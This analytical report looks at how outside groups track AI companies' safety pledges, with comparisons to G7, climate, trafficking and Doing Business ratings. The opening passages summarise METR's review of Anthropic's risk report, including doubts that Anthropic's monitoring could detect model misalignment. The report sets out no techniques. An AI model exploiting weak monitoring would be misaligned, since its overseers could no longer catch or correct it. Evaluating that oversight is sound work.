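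Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

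The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put much less trust in the company's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

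Jurkovic and colleagues therefore endorsed Anthropic much less strongly than their agreement on the rating might suggest. The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm weakens as models become more capable. A company that had shown its safeguards to be reliable would have a better basis for claiming that its next model would be safe too.

The reviewers saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep the examples confidential, but without the review, outsiders would have had too favourable an impression of its monitoring. Outsiders now know from the review that the withheld evidence was unfavourable, but they still can't judge how serious it was.

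METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether models could automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

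METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published reviews of both the original and the anticipated revision, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see what changed during the exchange, which few treaty reviews allow. The updated review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. These changes to a document are not evidence that Anthropic made its models safer.

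METR had much more access for two further publications on 5 November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This finding bears directly on the Seoul promise about risk thresholds, but it does not establish a breach. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report, so a tracker would have to decide which version applied.

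The public did not see more of the evidence when evaluators got greater access. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because the company wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. METR could share its broad conclusions and list which important evidence it could not discuss, but readers had to trust its interpretation of evidence that METR itself said could be interpreted in several ways.

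### Independence, access and money

METR's October review assessed whether a company's argument about risk was sound. A compliance review would check only whether the company did what its own safety framework requires. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would control the risks even if the company followed it. A company with a weak framework could pass a compliance review every year, just as a country with an easy NDC can get through the Paris review.

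The paper proposes designs that vary in thoroughness. In the least thorough, a large accounting firm would look at the company's policies and organisation charts, and the company would announce only that a review had taken place. A tracker would learn almost nothing about compliance from that announcement. In the most thorough, accountants and specialists would check a detailed list of controls every year, with access to internal records, staff and technical systems. The company would publish a summary and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

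Finding a suitable reviewer is difficult. Accounting firms know how to audit a large company but have little experience with frontier AI. Organisations such as METR have the technical knowledge, but in May 2025 the paper rated their experience of compliance reviews as low. It therefore suggests pairing the two, though this would complicate contracts and cause some confusion about who is responsible for the result.

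Giving reviewers more access also brings security risks. The paper cites research that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and a reviewer of an AI company might see information that would help someone steal a model. Access logs and secure reading rooms would reduce this risk. Employees may also hold back if they fear retaliation or worry about their confidentiality agreements. Private interviews and whistleblower protection would help them speak more openly.

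Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to confirm or disprove cleanly. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can check their reasoning and companies can't get away with choosing friendly reviewers. Her objection is strongest for broad claims that a risk is low, since a reviewer could still check whether a company ran a test on the date it promised.

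On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A tracker would need to define that pledge precisely, because either a short review of one document or a team with daily access to internal systems might satisfy it.

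Six METR employees now work at Anthropic, and the company cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A month before the announcement, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors face much stricter rules on personal conflicts of interest.

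Anthropic has lost its veto and can no longer suppress an unwelcome report, which answers part of this criticism. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that a bank cannot revoke, and METR has no such powers over Anthropic. Personal ties are harder to avoid because the field is small, and the people best able to assess frontier models have often worked with those who build them.

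Payment also creates a conflict of interest, because a reviewer that depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. METR has traditionally relied on donations and declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Donations may not cover yearly reviews of every frontier developer.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with the state regulator, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

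The factories that got the new system were chosen at random, so a selection effect cannot explain the difference. Unlike the Seoul signatories, the factories faced a regulator that could shut them down. Still, AI companies could copy the funding arrangement without any new law by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose their reviewers.

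## Scores and report cards by outside groups

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals at the University of Toronto, scores how well G7 leaders keep their summit promises. Its *G7/8 Compliance Studies* include a report for every summit since Lyon in 1996. The group publishes interim scores around the time the G7 presidency changes hands in January, and final scores shortly before the leaders meet again. Groups tracking AI summit pledges could use the same timetable.

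### Scoring governments between G7 summits

The group's analysts choose some of a summit's promises and mark each G7 member on each one. A mark of +1 means full compliance, 0 means partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 means the government failed to comply or acted against the promise. The formula (mark + 1) / 2 turns an average mark into a percentage, so a mark of 0 becomes 50 per cent.

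In the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (2026), van Nieuwstadt and Goheen applied this scale to 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. One of the 20 was to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU each got +1, while Japan and the United States got 0. The average score of 0.75 converts to 87.5 per cent ((0.75 + 1) / 2), which the report rounds to 88.

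A government could earn full marks on that promise by keeping an existing programme running, so the 88 per cent is weak evidence that the summit changed anything. The analysts scored one other AI promise, on using AI in energy systems and supply chains, and it also got 88 per cent. Both promises are about adopting AI, so the scores don't measure whether G7 members kept any promise on AI safety.

Average compliance across all 20 promises was 80 per cent. The published table holds 160 marks, of which 106 show full compliance, 45 partial compliance and 9 failure. The members would have kept 66 per cent of their promises if only full compliance counted, and 94 per cent if partial compliance counted too.

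The two previous cycles had averages of 92 and 96 per cent. But the group scores different promises each year, so the members may have become less reliable or the promises may have been harder to keep. Three of the 2025 promises had especially low scores: help for countries with debt problems, a common understanding of how governments persecute critics abroad, and a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. Without those three, the average would have been 86 per cent instead of 80. The analysts also chose priority promises rather than drawing them at random, so the average isn't an estimate of compliance with the 128 promises they left out.

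The lowest mark, −1, can mean either that a government did nothing or that it made matters worse. The United States got −1 on a promise that "reiterated" the leaders' commitment to peace in the Middle East, and the mark alone doesn't show which the analysts thought it had done. The Human Rights Committee's grades are clearer because the Committee reserves an E for governments that act against a recommendation.

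The analysts rely on public documents and media reports, and they may change a score if someone sends them new evidence. Because they publish every member's score, readers can check the arithmetic. For example, the report's text lists an average of +0.88 for the promise on border management, but the table shows +1 for all eight members. The overall result rounds to 80 per cent either way.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

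Suppose a tracker uses five indicators to assess an AI company's pledge. The company has met three and partly met a fourth, and there is no public evidence on the fifth.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no; missing evidence counts as no | 3/5 | 60% |
| Three-point scale; missing evidence counts as −1 | (3 + 0 − 1)/5 = 0.4, then (0.4 + 1)/2 | 70% |
| Yes or no; leave out the missing item | 3/4 | 75% |
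| Three-point scale; leave out the missing item | (3 + 0)/4 = 0.75, then (0.75 + 1)/2 | 88% |

In this example, the score depends more on how scorers treat missing evidence than on whether they give partial credit. Leaving out the fifth indicator adds 15 points under yes-or-no scoring and 17.5 on the three-point scale. Partial credit adds 10 points if the fifth indicator is counted and 12.5 if it is left out. Wang and colleagues used the harshest of these rules for the White House commitments.

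Leaving out the fifth indicator amounts to assuming that the company did as well on it as on the others. That is generous, because companies have more reason to publish evidence of success than of failure. The tracker could instead publish a range. On the three-point scale, the company would get 70 per cent if it failed the fifth indicator and 90 per cent if it met it. Reporting "70 to 90 per cent" would show readers how much the missing evidence could change the score.

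Weighting can change the score further. If the fifth indicator were the promise to hold back a dangerous model, a tracker might reasonably count it twice. If missing evidence counts as −1, the average mark would then be (3 + 0 − 2)/6, or 0.17, and the score would drop from 70 to 58 per cent.

### Letter grades for the Seoul commitments

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, runs the Seoul Tracker, which grades companies on the promises they made at the 2024 summit. It covered the sixteen original signatories when their deadline for publishing safety frameworks passed on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that Anthropic had earned the highest grade, a B−, and that six companies had received an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

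By that test, six companies, or 38 per cent, had complied. METR's count of published frameworks gives 60 per cent, but METR made its count in December 2025, included the four later signatories and checked only whether a framework existed. It would therefore count a company whose framework had vague thresholds, even though that company could fail the tracker's test.

Even counts of the missing frameworks differ. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published one, whereas *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* lists eight. The shorter list leaves out IBM and Samsung.

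The tracker's letter grades reflect both compliance and the Midas Project's judgment of each policy's quality. Six companies had apparently fulfilled every component, but none got an A. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. This criticism is useful, but someone who sees only a B− can't tell whether the company broke its promise or kept one that was too weak. A separate yes-or-no answer on compliance beside each grade would solve this.

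### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers much more than the Seoul commitments. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety is about preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

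The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and their own survey of the companies. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in the areas that matched each reviewer's expertise. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

Reviewers could decide how much each indicator mattered within an area, so an expert could ignore a trivial item or mark a company down heavily for one serious failure. The disadvantage is that readers cannot work out a grade from the evidence, as they can with the G7 scores.

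The institute used American grade points, in which a B− is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a D− 0.7 and an F zero. The published grades are consistent with rounding each average down to the next letter. The last column shows the grades the companies would have received if the institute had rounded to the nearest letter.

| Company | Average | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
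| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral AI | 0.33 | F | F |

If the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rounded averages to the nearest letter grade, one company would fail instead of three, and the institute's finding that no company scored above a C+ would no longer hold. A small difference in average can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI got a C+ in the 2025 index with an average of 2.31 and a C in 2026 with 2.28, although the 2.28 still appears as a C+ in one passage of the 2026 report.

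The choice of areas also affects the grades. The institute included existential safety because it considers planning for such risks a pressing need, although it acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover it. Every company scored poorly in this area, and six of the nine got an F. Without it, Anthropic's average would rise to about 2.9, which is a B− even after rounding down.

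The index is a poor measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments. The commitments have their own indicator, but it is one of ten under information sharing and would make up one-sixtieth of the overall score if all ten had equal weight. The safety frameworks area covers the same promise in more depth, but reviewers graded quality there rather than compliance. xAI, which had published a framework, got a D. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai and had published nothing, got a D−, partly because reviewers gave it credit for having a safety team. Alibaba, which had no framework but had never promised one, also got a D−.

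Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Under the Seoul indicator, the institute records that Anthropic had put most of its framework into practice, citing Anthropic's own survey response. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

Five of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, completed the survey, and they took the top five places. One possible reason is that companies that care more about safety are more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also fills gaps in the evidence, and it is itself one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't respond, so that one indicator could have decided which of them came fifth.

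Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Mistral's argument that business customers can build in the safety controls they need. The objection to the method is fair for some indicators, such as the one on stopping customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. A company can publish one whether or not it releases its weights, and Mistral promised at Seoul to do so.

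### Scoring the frameworks themselves

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates only the safety frameworks. In its study of twelve of them, Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria in four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. The team weighted the criteria within each part by how important it thought they were.

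Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. The team also combined the highest score any company achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
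| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could copy the most from each other in governance. Only Anthropic described an executive responsible for risk in any detail, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. A company that calls such measures unrealistic would have to explain why a competitor has already committed to them. However, the 54 per cent figure combines written promises, which some of the companies may not have kept. Adopting all of them at once could also cost much more than adopting a few.

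A company that copied its competitors would still have large gaps in its framework. No framework got more than 10 per cent for a process to discover kinds of risk that the company hadn't already listed. The team called its standard aspirational, and that standard is stricter than the Seoul commitments. For example, frameworks lost marks for phrases such as "as appropriate", which the Seoul text also uses.

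### Grading documents and grading conduct

A framework can score well even if the company ignores it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document where developers normally report a model's test results and limits. xAI had promised in its framework to share such results. An earlier draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published that August, dropped them.

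xAI's score of 16 per cent takes no account of the missing model card, because the team graded only the text of the framework. The team had considered a wider range of documents in its first ratings, in 2024. It narrowed the scope partly because large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage. It also wanted to grade lasting commitments, since a research paper may describe something a company did only once.

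The narrower scope makes the comparison of frameworks fairer, but it also gives companies an incentive to replace "we may" with "we will", which raises their score whether or not they intend to follow through. A cautious company that promises only what it is sure to do will get a lower score.

Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, assesses governments' climate targets and policies separately. Its analysts estimate what a country's emissions will be if it meets its target and what they will be under its current policies. They compare both estimates with the emissions cuts that would limit global warming to 1.5°C and with estimates of the country's fair share of the effort. The ratings run in five steps from compatible with the Paris Agreement to "critically insufficient". The analysts can also compare the two emissions estimates with each other to judge whether the country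 is on course to meet its target.

Climate Action Tracker's *South Korea* page shows the value of assessing both a country's target and its policies. It criticises the 2030 target as too weak and also finds that current policies will not achieve it. Strengthening only the target would make South Korea's promise look better but compliance less likely, and with stronger policies alone the country could comply with an inadequate target. The analysts can also warn of probable failure years before the deadline, while the government can still act.

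AI trackers have no equivalent of tonnes of carbon dioxide, so they can't make such projections. They could still rate each company separately on how demanding its framework is and whether it followed it. The first rating will always involve value judgements. SaferAI had to decide that AI companies should meet the standards of aviation, much as climate analysts have to decide what share of the effort is fair for a rich country.

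The second result requires evidence of what companies did, and some of it is public. In September 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The group argued that this may have violated California's AI safety law, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The accusation is easier to test than a letter grade because anyone can look for the assessments and compare their dates with the release dates, although lawyers may disagree about what the law requires.

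Companies sometimes disclose conduct that bears on their pledges. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. If internal use counts as deployment under the Seoul commitments, it is unclear whether OpenAI complied, because its own staff may have assessed the risks earlier.

### How far reviewers agree

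Scores are more credible when people working separately reach the same result. Wang and colleagues reported that two scorers working separately agreed about three-quarters of the time. At SaferAI, one researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed everything, and the team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably removed mistakes, but it doesn't show how often two new scorers would have agreed.

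The team published its reasons, with quotations, for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. A company that disputes a score can find the relevant passage and argue about it.

The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. An average of 2.0 could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half the reviewers gave an A and the other half an F. The report does show some disagreement. When reviewers graded governance at companies that disclose very little, some found almost nothing to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of these companies punishing whistleblowers. The institute could publish the spread of grades for each company without revealing who gave which.

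Raters also rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21 per cent to 20. AI Lab Watch, researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's project, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. The Future of Life Institute also puts Google DeepMind well ahead. The SaferAI team explains that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments, while the other two raters also consider things such as safety research. Neither order is wrong, but anyone who calls one company "safer" than the other needs to specify what the rater measured.

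The Seoul Tracker, the institute's index and the SaferAI study all put Anthropic first. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratings aren't fully independent. The institute's own reviewers graded the area on safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. If SaferAI had missed a document, the institute's reviewers might have missed it too.

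### Money and advocacy

Raters need money, and some want particular policies. Volunteer analysts produce the G7 Research Group's compliance reports without direct funding. The Midas Project refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves it dependent on other donors. In a funding appeal, The Midas Project said it would consider closing or changing direction if it saw no clear signs of impact. This gives it some reason to publish results that attract attention.

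SaferAI has a different kind of conflict of interest. It helped write G42's safety framework, and G42 then came third in SaferAI's study with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The help may have improved the framework or made it resemble SaferAI's checklist. SaferAI discloses the connection in the study, but having someone else score G42 would have been a stronger safeguard.

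The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios notes that several of the institute's reviewers share those concerns. The institute addresses doubts about bias by choosing reviewers with expertise and no conflicts of interest. Experts who worry about a risk may also know the most about it. Still, reviewers who thought the risk remote would probably have graded existential safety more leniently.

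Advocacy also affects the choice of indicators. One indicator in the index is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. Another is the company's position on AI safety laws. A company could keep every promise it made at Seoul and still oppose the ban, so a compliance score should exclude both indicators. Readers who share the institute's goals may find them informative, and others can disregard them if the index reports them separately.

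### Changing the indicators

Trackers have to update their indicators as AI changes, which can change a company's score even if the company has done nothing new. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute added indicators on serious incidents and military uses of AI to the current harms area of its index. A company with several military contracts could therefore get a lower grade than in 2025, when the index had no indicator for them.

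Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of an index that scores how much AI companies disclose. The first two editions used the same indicators. For the third, the researchers raised the standard for useful information, added new topics and paid more attention to how companies operate. They also gathered the evidence themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, while most of the others submitted reports. A drop in a company's score between the second and third editions could therefore reflect less disclosure, a stricter standard or a difference in how the researchers found the information.

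Companies also rewrite the documents that trackers score. SaferAI's score of 34 per cent for Anthropic applies to a policy from May 2025. The company replaced that policy in February 2026, so the score, if quoted without its date, could be mistaken for a rating of the current one.

InfluenceMap, a research group that scores companies' lobbying on climate policy, keeps old evidence on file but gives it less weight as time passes. This keeps scores current without erasing the record, but it can also improve a company's score just because the company has stayed quiet since its last offence. For a promise with a fixed deadline, such as publishing a framework by the Paris summit, old evidence should keep its full weight, because nothing a company does later changes whether it met the deadline.

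When a tracker changes its indicators, it can score companies under both the old and new sets for one edition. If a company gets 60 per cent under the old set and 50 under the new one, the 10-point difference comes from the method. Any change from the previous edition under the old set comes from new evidence about the company, or from reviewers judging the same evidence differently. Scoring under both sets roughly doubles the scoring work for that edition, which is a serious burden for a group run by volunteers or a few staff.

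## Whether ratings and public criticism changed what governments did

Governments have faced international ratings for decades, and researchers have tested whether a bad rating changes policy. The clearest evidence that it does comes from two ratings with powerful sponsors: the US government's grades on human trafficking and the World Bank's ranking of business regulation. Studies of human-rights treaties and of public criticism have produced much more mixed results.

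### Grading countries on human trafficking

The US State Department has published its Trafficking in Persons Report every year since 2001. The report grades governments on how well they combat trafficking, from Tier 1 (the best) to Tier 3 (the worst). In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tier 2 and Tier 3. A country with a bad grade can lose American aid, though that has rarely happened.

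Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), tested whether the grades led countries to make trafficking a crime. They counted a law only if it covered both sex and labour trafficking of men, women and children and set minimum sentences of three to five years. The first report graded 79 countries and later ones almost all, so Kelley and Simmons could compare countries in the report with those not yet in it. They estimated the chance that a country without such a law would pass one in a given year, for 160 countries between 2000 and 2011. They took into account civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, laws in neighbouring countries and whether the country had ratified the UN's 2000 protocol on trafficking.

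Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass a law in a given year as countries outside it. If a country outside the report had a 3 per cent chance each year, a similar country in the report would have a chance of about 11 per cent. Over five years, the chance of a new law would be 14 per cent for the country outside the report and 44 per cent for the one in it.

| Grade | Share of all grades | Likelihood of passing a law, compared with countries outside the report |
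|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18% | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | About half | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 21% | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 11% | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The two lowest grades had the strongest association with new laws. Tier 2, the most common grade, may have had little effect, since Tier 2 countries did not differ clearly from countries outside the report by the usual statistical standard. A country that fell to the watch list or below for the first time was about twice as likely to pass a law in the third year afterwards. That delay is plausible, since parliaments take time to change criminal law.

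Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the State Department gave bad grades mainly to countries that were about to act anyway, which would have made the results misleading. Countries with bad grades tended to be less democratic and more corrupt than others, which should have made new laws less likely. But they also had more anti-trafficking groups and were more likely to have ratified the UN protocol, which requires such laws. In Jordan's case, the United States apparently used the watch list to speed up a law that was already on its way. The main results held when Kelley and Simmons left out the European Union or the first four years of the report.

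The study's weakest point is that governments can face other pressure alongside a grade. American embassies gather information for the report from local ministries, police and campaigners, and diplomats can also press a government privately. The main models account for American aid but not for diplomacy, so they can't separate its effect from that of the grade. The study also measured laws on paper, which Kelley and Simmons point out are easier to pass than to enforce, and the results don't show that fewer people were trafficked.

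### Why officials care about a rating

Kelley and Simmons describe three ways a rating can influence a government. One is by affecting the reputation of the officials responsible. When the State Department moved Pakistan off the watch list, the interior ministry issued a press release crediting its minister by name and announcing that the country's stature had improved. Another is by helping domestic critics. After Honduras received a Tier 2 grade in 2004, the newspaper *El Heraldo* urged the government to do better, partly to protect American cooperation and partly because it had a legal and moral duty to do so.

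Investors and donors may also respond to ratings. Investors use credit ratings, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, uses other organisations' indicators to decide which countries qualify for its grants. A government may therefore change its policy to please an investor or donor even if it doesn't care what the rater thinks.

The effect of a rating depends on who issues it. Kelley and Simmons suggest that a competitiveness index from Switzerland carries more weight than the same index would from Russia. The United States has both credibility with many governments and the power to reward or punish them, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Aid alone doesn't explain the results, because countries that received no American aid also responded to being in the report. In her 2017 book *Scorecard Diplomacy*, Kelley used leaked diplomatic cables, interviews and a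 survey of anti-trafficking groups to study how officials reacted. She found that many worried about their country's image and their own. Such records are good evidence of motives, although officials speaking to American diplomats have some reason to sound concerned.

### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

In 2006 the World Bank began ranking countries by how quickly and cheaply businesses could operate under their rules. Its staff had argued the year before that a single rank would create pressure for reform because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Many leaders set targets for their country's rank. President Vladimir Putin, for example, wanted Russia to rise from 120th place in 2011 to 20th by 2018.

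Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, compared the rules for starting a business in 134 countries before and after the ranking began. Beyond an existing trend towards simpler rules, they found that the number of procedures fell by about 2 per cent and the cost by about 5 per cent. They found no clear change in the number of days or the minimum capital required.

The paper describes these effects as modest, and neither of the two positive results is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The comparison is also difficult because the World Bank ranked every country at once, which left no unranked group, and it had published the underlying data since 2002. Some governments may have responded to the data before 2006, and others may have simplified their rules later for unrelated reasons.

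Doshi and colleagues have better evidence that a bad rank can influence investors. They asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they would be to recommend investing in an unnamed country, on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income, which were India's. One group was also told that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another was told that it ranked 130th, and a third was given no rank.

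The group that saw the rank of 30 scored the country 1.13 points higher than the group that saw 130, but only 0.15 points higher than the group that saw no rank, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the effect in this experiment therefore came from the poor rank, which lowered the score by 0.98 points compared with no rank. Adjusting for the investors' backgrounds reduced that gap to 0.59 points and made the harm less certain. Investors making real decisions also have far more than five facts about a country, so a ranking probably matters less to them.

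India's government clearly believed the ranking mattered. Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised to lift the country from 130th place to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, officials published 46 proposals that closely followed the index's components. The government cut the time needed to register a business from 27 days to one and began ranking India's states in a similar way. When the country rose thirty places to 100th, Modi used the result against his political opponents. He had come to office as a pro-business reformer and would probably have changed some of these rules anyway, but the index influenced which ones he chose.

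Beth Simmons co-wrote the studies of trafficking grades, Doing Business and torture reviews, so their broadly positive findings come from a small circle of researchers. The same results from an unconnected team would be more reassuring.

### Reforms that improve the score

Governments can raise a score without making much difference to the underlying problem. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2014 the countries with committees rose 11 places on average, while the others fell 13. They carried out more reforms and also gained more from each one, about 1.03 places compared with 0.55 elsewhere.

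The committees may have chosen reforms for their effect on the ranking, or they may have been better at completing useful ones. Doshi and colleagues don't judge the quality of the reforms, though they compare the process to teaching to a test. An earlier study gives more reason for doubt. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2011) compared the index's measures of formal rules with surveys of firms' experiences and found the two largely unrelated. Some firms in countries ranked low for construction permits got them faster than firms in higher-ranked countries.

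Governments could also climb the Doing Business ranking by improving procedures in one or two cities while firms elsewhere saw no change. This was possible because the ranking covered only the largest city in most countries, and only Delhi and Mumbai in India.

The World Bank suspended its Doing Business ranking in August 2020 after finding irregularities in the data. Its review that December identified problems with the figures for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. With corrected data, China would have ranked 85th instead of 78th. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the Bank's leaders. The leaders were then negotiating an increase in the Bank's capital and needed China's support. Kristalina Georgieva, the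 Bank's chief executive in 2017, disputed the findings. The Bank ended Doing Business when it published the report.

Errors in an influential index can also spread to other indexes. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* notes that several indexes used Doing Business data, including the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index. A country with an inflated Doing Business score could therefore look better in other rankings, which would then seem to confirm the score.

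The World Bank had enough standing to make governments compete, but it also depended on those governments for money. Any intergovernmental body that graded countries on AI would have the same problem. Publishing the raw data and every later change to it would at least make tampering easier to detect.

### Human-rights treaties and the problem of better monitoring

Governments that ratify a human-rights treaty make a binding pledge, but for many treaties hardly anyone checks whether they keep it. Hathaway studied 166 countries over nearly forty years in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). She compared their records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation with what she would expect from their wealth, political system, wars and previous record.

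Ratification usually made no measurable difference. Hathaway found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practice, and several seemed to be associated with worse practice, although fully democratic countries that ratified tended to do better. Some of the negative results depended on whether she controlled for fixed differences between countries. The Genocide Convention was associated with worse records only when she did, and the Convention against Torture only when she did not.

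Hathaway suggested that ratifying a treaty could relieve pressure on a government, which gets credit for joining and can put off expensive reforms if nobody monitors it closely. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, similarly argued that governments often ratify treaties as window dressing. The same worry is plausible for AI declarations, because a government can get favourable publicity for endorsing one and face no questions afterwards.

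But Hathaway also warned that countries with bad records might be more likely to ratify, and that outsiders might know more about abuses in countries that had ratified. The political scientist Christopher Fariss developed a version of the second point in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017). Monitors now look harder for abuse, search in more places and classify more acts as abuse than they used to. Suppose monitors found 50 of a country's 100 cases of torture in 1985, and 54 of its 60 cases in 2005. The number of recorded cases would have risen, although torture had fallen by 40 per cent.

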